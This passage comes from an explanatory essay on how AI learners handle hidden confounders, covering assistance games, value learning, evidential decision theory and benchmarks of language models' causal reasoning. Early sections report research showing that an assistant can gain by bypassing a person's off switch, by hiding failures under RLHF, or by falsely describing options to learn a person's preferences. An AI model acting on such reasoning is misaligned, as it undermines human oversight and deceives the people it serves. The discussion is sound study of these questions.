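| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. With version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. With version 2.0 it is worth +2, so they agree. The average result over all four cases is 1.

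The pair can do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking, which can lose at most 1, and asks only when the code is new. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is new, and allows it only on version 2.0. This raises the average result to 1.75. An assistant that shares the person's goals exactly therefore has a reason to bypass the off switch, even though the person is perfectly rational. If either of them could tell the other what they know, the average would be 2, and whoever had all the information could safely decide.

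Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. They also prove that it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant beyond what it knows. Giving the person more information does not always make the assistant defer more.

In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait if the code is of one type and run the other type without asking. The extra information makes a better joint plan possible, and in this case that plan involves less waiting. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect.

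These results assume that the assistant and the person have the same goals and both understand the game. An assistant that had inferred the wrong goals from confounded data would also see reasons, though bad ones, to act without asking. Someone who cares more about keeping control than about the average result might therefore require the assistant to wait every time and accept an average of 1 instead of 1.75.

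Learning to cooperate is also harder than following a plan that both sides already know. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) compares how much a human and a machine can expect to lose while learning to decide together. If they share all their information, the loss can grow as slowly as √(ln N), where N is the number of policies they are considering. With private information and reasoning that the other side cannot inspect, the loss may grow with √N. For 1,000 policies, these factors are about 2.6 and 32.

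### Assistants that control what people see

An assistant can also change the information a person's choice depends on, sometimes by revealing more. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software on a machine where error messages are turned off. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, so a person who can't tell should not run the experiment and gets 0. If the assistant turns the messages on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average result is 0.5. In this game the best assistant reveals its failures, whereas the RLHF example of Lang and colleagues rewarded hiding them.

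In other games, even an assistant that shares the person's goals does best by hiding something. Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons, one of which is to communicate what the assistant knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which will work on the machine. If it can't tell the person, it can remove the incompatible versions from the list. Without realising that any are missing, the person will then choose one that works.

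Another reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Under the noisy-choice model with β set to 1, a person who has read the manual will often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so the person nearly always chooses it. The average result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This advantage is small and depends on the noisy-choice model accurately describing how people make mistakes.

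The third reason is to find out what someone wants. A person has to choose between two computers for a job, and both have only ordinary processors. The person cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about which company made the chips, so their choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant can learn the stronger one by falsely describing one of the computers as having graphics processors and seeing which the person picks. It can then make better choices for them later.

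This is an experiment on the person, and the assistant gets the information by deceiving them. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to hide or falsify anything if both sides can communicate freely and understand each other. They doubt that these conditions always hold in practice, because answering questions takes time and effort, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other.

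## Whether more capable models correct for hidden reasons

Experiments, questions and deferral all take people's time or expose them to risk. A learner would not need them if it could work out the hidden context itself, as a good epidemiologist often can. Anyone who knows some medicine and sees only the bottom row of the ward's table will suspect that the treated patients were sicker.

Roger Dearnaley, the reader of Steinhardt's post who objected that a capable learner would replace a badly fitting model, expects any AI suited to learning human values to do this. Dearnaley calls value learning a full research project in anthropology, so the system would have to be able to do science. It would learn what people want and how the world works at the same time. Language models also learn from guidelines, case reports and arguments in which people explain why they did things. Humans get much of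 their causal knowledge from reading too, and few of those who believe that smoking causes cancer have run a trial.

### What ability cannot get from the same record

The main objection is that ability adds no data. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | explanation A) / P(record | explanation B).

Let A be the ward where the drug saves lives, and B the lookalike ward where it kills. Both predict the bottom row exactly, so the last fraction is 1, and a learner that initially assigns A a 95% probability still assigns it 95% after data from a million patients.

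A capable learner can have a better chance of inferring the drug's effect correctly, because it knows how hospitals work. But it needs to know how much sicker the treated patients were, not only that they were sicker. To find the drug's effect on them, it has to subtract the gap in death rates that would have existed without the drug, 43.3 points, from the apparent harm of 24.6 points. If it guesses that the gap was 20 points, it will infer that the drug raised their death rate by 4.6 points. If it guesses 60, it will infer a fall of 35.4 points, almost twice the real fall of 18.7. Language models may be poor at such guesses. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared what models know about population statistics with large surveys, and found the two "consistently and substantially misaligned".

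Data from more places may not help either. Suppose a second hospital uses the same drug and its doctors have the same habits, but only 10% of its patients are severe cases. About 21% of its treated patients die, compared with 37% on the first ward. A model trained on 1,000 patients from each, without hospital labels, predicts a 34% death rate for treated patients, which is wrong for both places. A million more patients from each would not change that. Labelling the hospitals would correct the predictions, but the drug would still look harmful in both places.

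A large network may be able to infer variables that nobody recorded. For example, it might recognise a hospital from the way its staff write dates. Gregor Mendel also inferred units of inheritance that he could not see, but he had experimental evidence because he chose which plants to cross. Larger models may also compress their data better, which would favour real causes over shallow patterns because real causes explain more at once. This can work if the real cause leaves traces elsewhere in the data. But if two explanations fit every record equally well, compression favours the shorter one, which may be false.

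According to a comment on *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a model trained on a fixed set of texts learns P(X | Y), but to act well it needs P(X | do(A)), the consequences of its own actions. Further training on those consequences would supply new evidence. However, if that training rewards only accurate prediction in the new setting, the model may just learn that setting's correlations.

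### Would an evidential reasoner withhold HIV drugs?

Decision theorists similarly disagree about what a reasoner can achieve by considering everything it knows. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it, while causal decision theory rates it by what it would bring about. Critics of the evidential theory point out that HIV patients on combination therapy die more often than other HIV patients, because doctors give it to the sickest. They conclude that an evidential reasoner would withhold the drugs.

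Defenders answer that no sensible reasoner would equate "I give this patient the drug" with "a doctor in the records gave a patient the drug". The doctors had seen how ill their patients were. A reasoner that has not seen this patient's condition is not responding to it, so its choice is not evidence that the patient is very ill.

The critics then pose a harder case, with two courses of treatment. In this version, which uses invented numbers, a coin toss decides who gets the first course. Afterwards, 80% of the patients who had it show good vital signs, compared with 40% of the rest. Doctors then give the second course to 90% of patients with bad signs and 10% of those with good signs. The second course lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% when the signs are bad, and from 10% to 5% when they are good. The same records support three different calculations.

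| Method | Deaths with both courses | Deaths with neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the raw death rates | 29% | 16% |
| Average over the vital signs of all patients | 19% | 26% |
| Average over the vital signs that follow each first choice | 12% | 34% |

The last row is correct. With *a*₀ and *a*₁ for the two treatment decisions and *v* for the vital signs, it uses

P(death | do(*a*₀, *a*₁)) = Σ P(death | *a*₀, *v*, *a*₁) × P(*v* | *a*₀).

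The middle row leaves out the benefit that the first course brings by improving the vital signs, the same problem that arose with CD4 counts in the zidovudine study. The formula still works if an unrecorded aspect of health affects both the vital signs and survival, as long as the doctors based the second decision only on the record. A reasoner therefore does not always need to observe the hidden variable.

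But suppose the doctors had measured the vital signs first and used them to decide on both courses. The records could contain the same frequencies, yet the middle row would be correct. So the defenders are right that a reasoner who takes everything into account will treat the patient, provided that "everything" includes the order of events and the doctors' reasons. As the critics point out, this is causal knowledge, which the reasoner cannot get from the frequencies.

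In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) agrees that sophisticated versions of the evidential theory avoid the usual mistakes by, in effect, conditioning on confounders, but he describes cases where he thinks this fails. In one, a machine works only when its setting matches a hidden state, and the two possible states are equally common. Left alone, the setting matches and the machine works 90% of the time. Forcing the setting either way cuts this to 50%, so it is best to leave it alone.

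Vassend argues that the evidential theory cannot represent this reasoning, because it implies that an action that makes no difference to the outcome is never the best one. The overall chance of success is an average over the possible actions, so if interfering lowers the chance, leaving the machine alone has to raise it above the average. A causal model can represent the reasoning. The example also resembles a ward whose doctors respond well to something only they can see.

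### Reasons written down in text

A language model that reads doctors' notes might recover how severe a patient's illness was when a database leaves this out. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to fill in missing confounders. How well this can work depends on what people wrote down.

Suppose the ward's doctors write "looks very ill" in the notes of nine in ten severe cases, chosen without regard to treatment, and never in the notes of a mild one. Even if a model reads every note perfectly and an analyst adjusts for what it finds, the treatment appears to lower the death rate by 2.5 points, when it really lowers it by 13. The 60 severe cases without the remark are grouped with the mild ones, and 54 of them were treated, so treatment still looks dangerous in that group. A more capable model could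 not correct this, because the notes for those 60 cases don't contain the remark.

A language model can also suggest what might be missing. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gave four models the key facts from four published observational studies, on smoking, back pain, Alzheimer's disease and environmental health. It asked them to name possible unmeasured confounders and to calculate an E-value, which is the strength a confounder would need to explain away a result. If treated patients die RR times as often as untreated ones, then

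E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

On the ward, the risk ratio is 2.9 and the E-value is 5.3. A confounder could account for all of the apparent harm if it were 5.3 times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and multiplied the risk of death by 5.3. Severe illness is 6.5 times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk by at least 12, so it exceeds both thresholds. A model could easily identify severe illness as a possible confounder and calculate the E-value correctly, but it would need data on severity, or a good estimate from elsewhere, to establish that the confounding was strong enough.

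### How language models do on tests

Early results gave little reason to expect scale alone to help. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring from counterfactual statements that one event did not cause another, but no model beat chance at inferring that it did. Targeted training has worked better. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about interventions and counterfactuals rose steadily with the number of simulated training problems, and that making the problems gradually more complex also helped.

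With real datasets, a model must also choose what to adjust for. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions about 139 datasets from political science papers and textbooks. The model received a description of the variables and could run code. It had to specify the research design and the variables to control for, then estimate the effect. It named the right design for 81% of questions and included all the necessary controls for 75.9%. Only 37.9% of its specifications were right in every detail, partly because it sometimes used the wrong technical name for the quantity it was estimating, which was its main mistake on 28 questions. Its estimate fell within the reference answer's margin of error 83.3% of the time.

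Forty of the questions required the model to adjust for recorded differences between treated and untreated people. It wrongly classified 24 of these as randomised trials that needed no adjustment. All 24 came from one family of textbook datasets about home visits to young children, so this may be a single mistake repeated. The description listed 25 characteristics of the families but did not state that the visits were randomly assigned. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question caused the error.

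*Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) found that models also consistently overestimate causal links, and that the highest scores often came from ignoring uncertainty. For a record like the ward's bottom row, the right answer is that the data cannot settle the question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes that option in some of its 454 short cases to test whether models such as GPT-5.2 abstain when they should.

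Recent models do very well when someone else has framed the question. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) let models take samples and run experiments in simulated worlds with known causes. Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of the simpler questions correctly with at least one version of the software that ran them. In a second, much harder test, a production system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, had started to perform badly. The model had 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change, and by how much. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which its recommendation achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement.

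| What makes the problem hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounding makes something harmless look like the cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The records contain only selected cases | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounding reverses the apparent direction of an effect | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| There are two independent causes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

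The third row most resembles the ward, where a helpful treatment looks harmful. Each GPT figure comes from three runs on each of six worlds, so the gap between 56% and 39% is only ten successes versus seven. Across all types of world, the GPT-6 models tried the right controls in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so only 44% of the time. When the GPT-6 models failed, it was usually because they missed the right dose or a second control.

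Results depend heavily on how well the question is framed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models when Chen and colleagues specified the question, but it almost never repaired a failing system. Running experiments also matters more than having a sophisticated model. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them fixed 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for the best model. However, the designers assigned each control's effect at random, so knowledge of greenhouses or hospitals was a poor guide, and capable models lost one of their main advantages. That knowledge would be more useful in a real ward, but a model would not be allowed to run 15 experiments on patients.

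### Explaining confounding and learning from confounded choices

These tests measure how well a model answers questions about cause and effect, not whether it has picked up a confounded preference from its training. A model that can explain the error may still have picked up such a preference.

The programming assistant's raters usually wanted short answers to technically worded requests because most of the people who wrote such requests were experts. A reward model that sees only the wording, and correctly treats it as having no effect on the length people want, predicts that 55% of raters will choose the short answer to any request. A reward model that relies on the wording predicts 83% for technical requests and 27% for plain ones. Training usually minimises the average of −ln(the probability given to the rater's actual choice), which is 0.69 for the first model and 0.52 for the second.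 Training therefore favours the second model, however well the underlying language model could explain the mistake if asked.

A more capable model might still notice that a request full of technical terms also mentions homework, and infer that the writer is a beginner. That would improve its predictions for both raters and pupils, as long as some of the raters had left similar clues. But the same skill also makes a model better at finding clues that stop working when circumstances change, like the compass in the mazes of Tagor and colleagues.

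de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that "access to more information can yield worse performance". *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a network that copies a driver and can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, the same mistake as treating whoever wears a yellow wristband on the ward. To correct this, de Haan and colleagues train policies for many possible causal graphs at once, then choose among them by letting the learner act or by asking the expert what to do.
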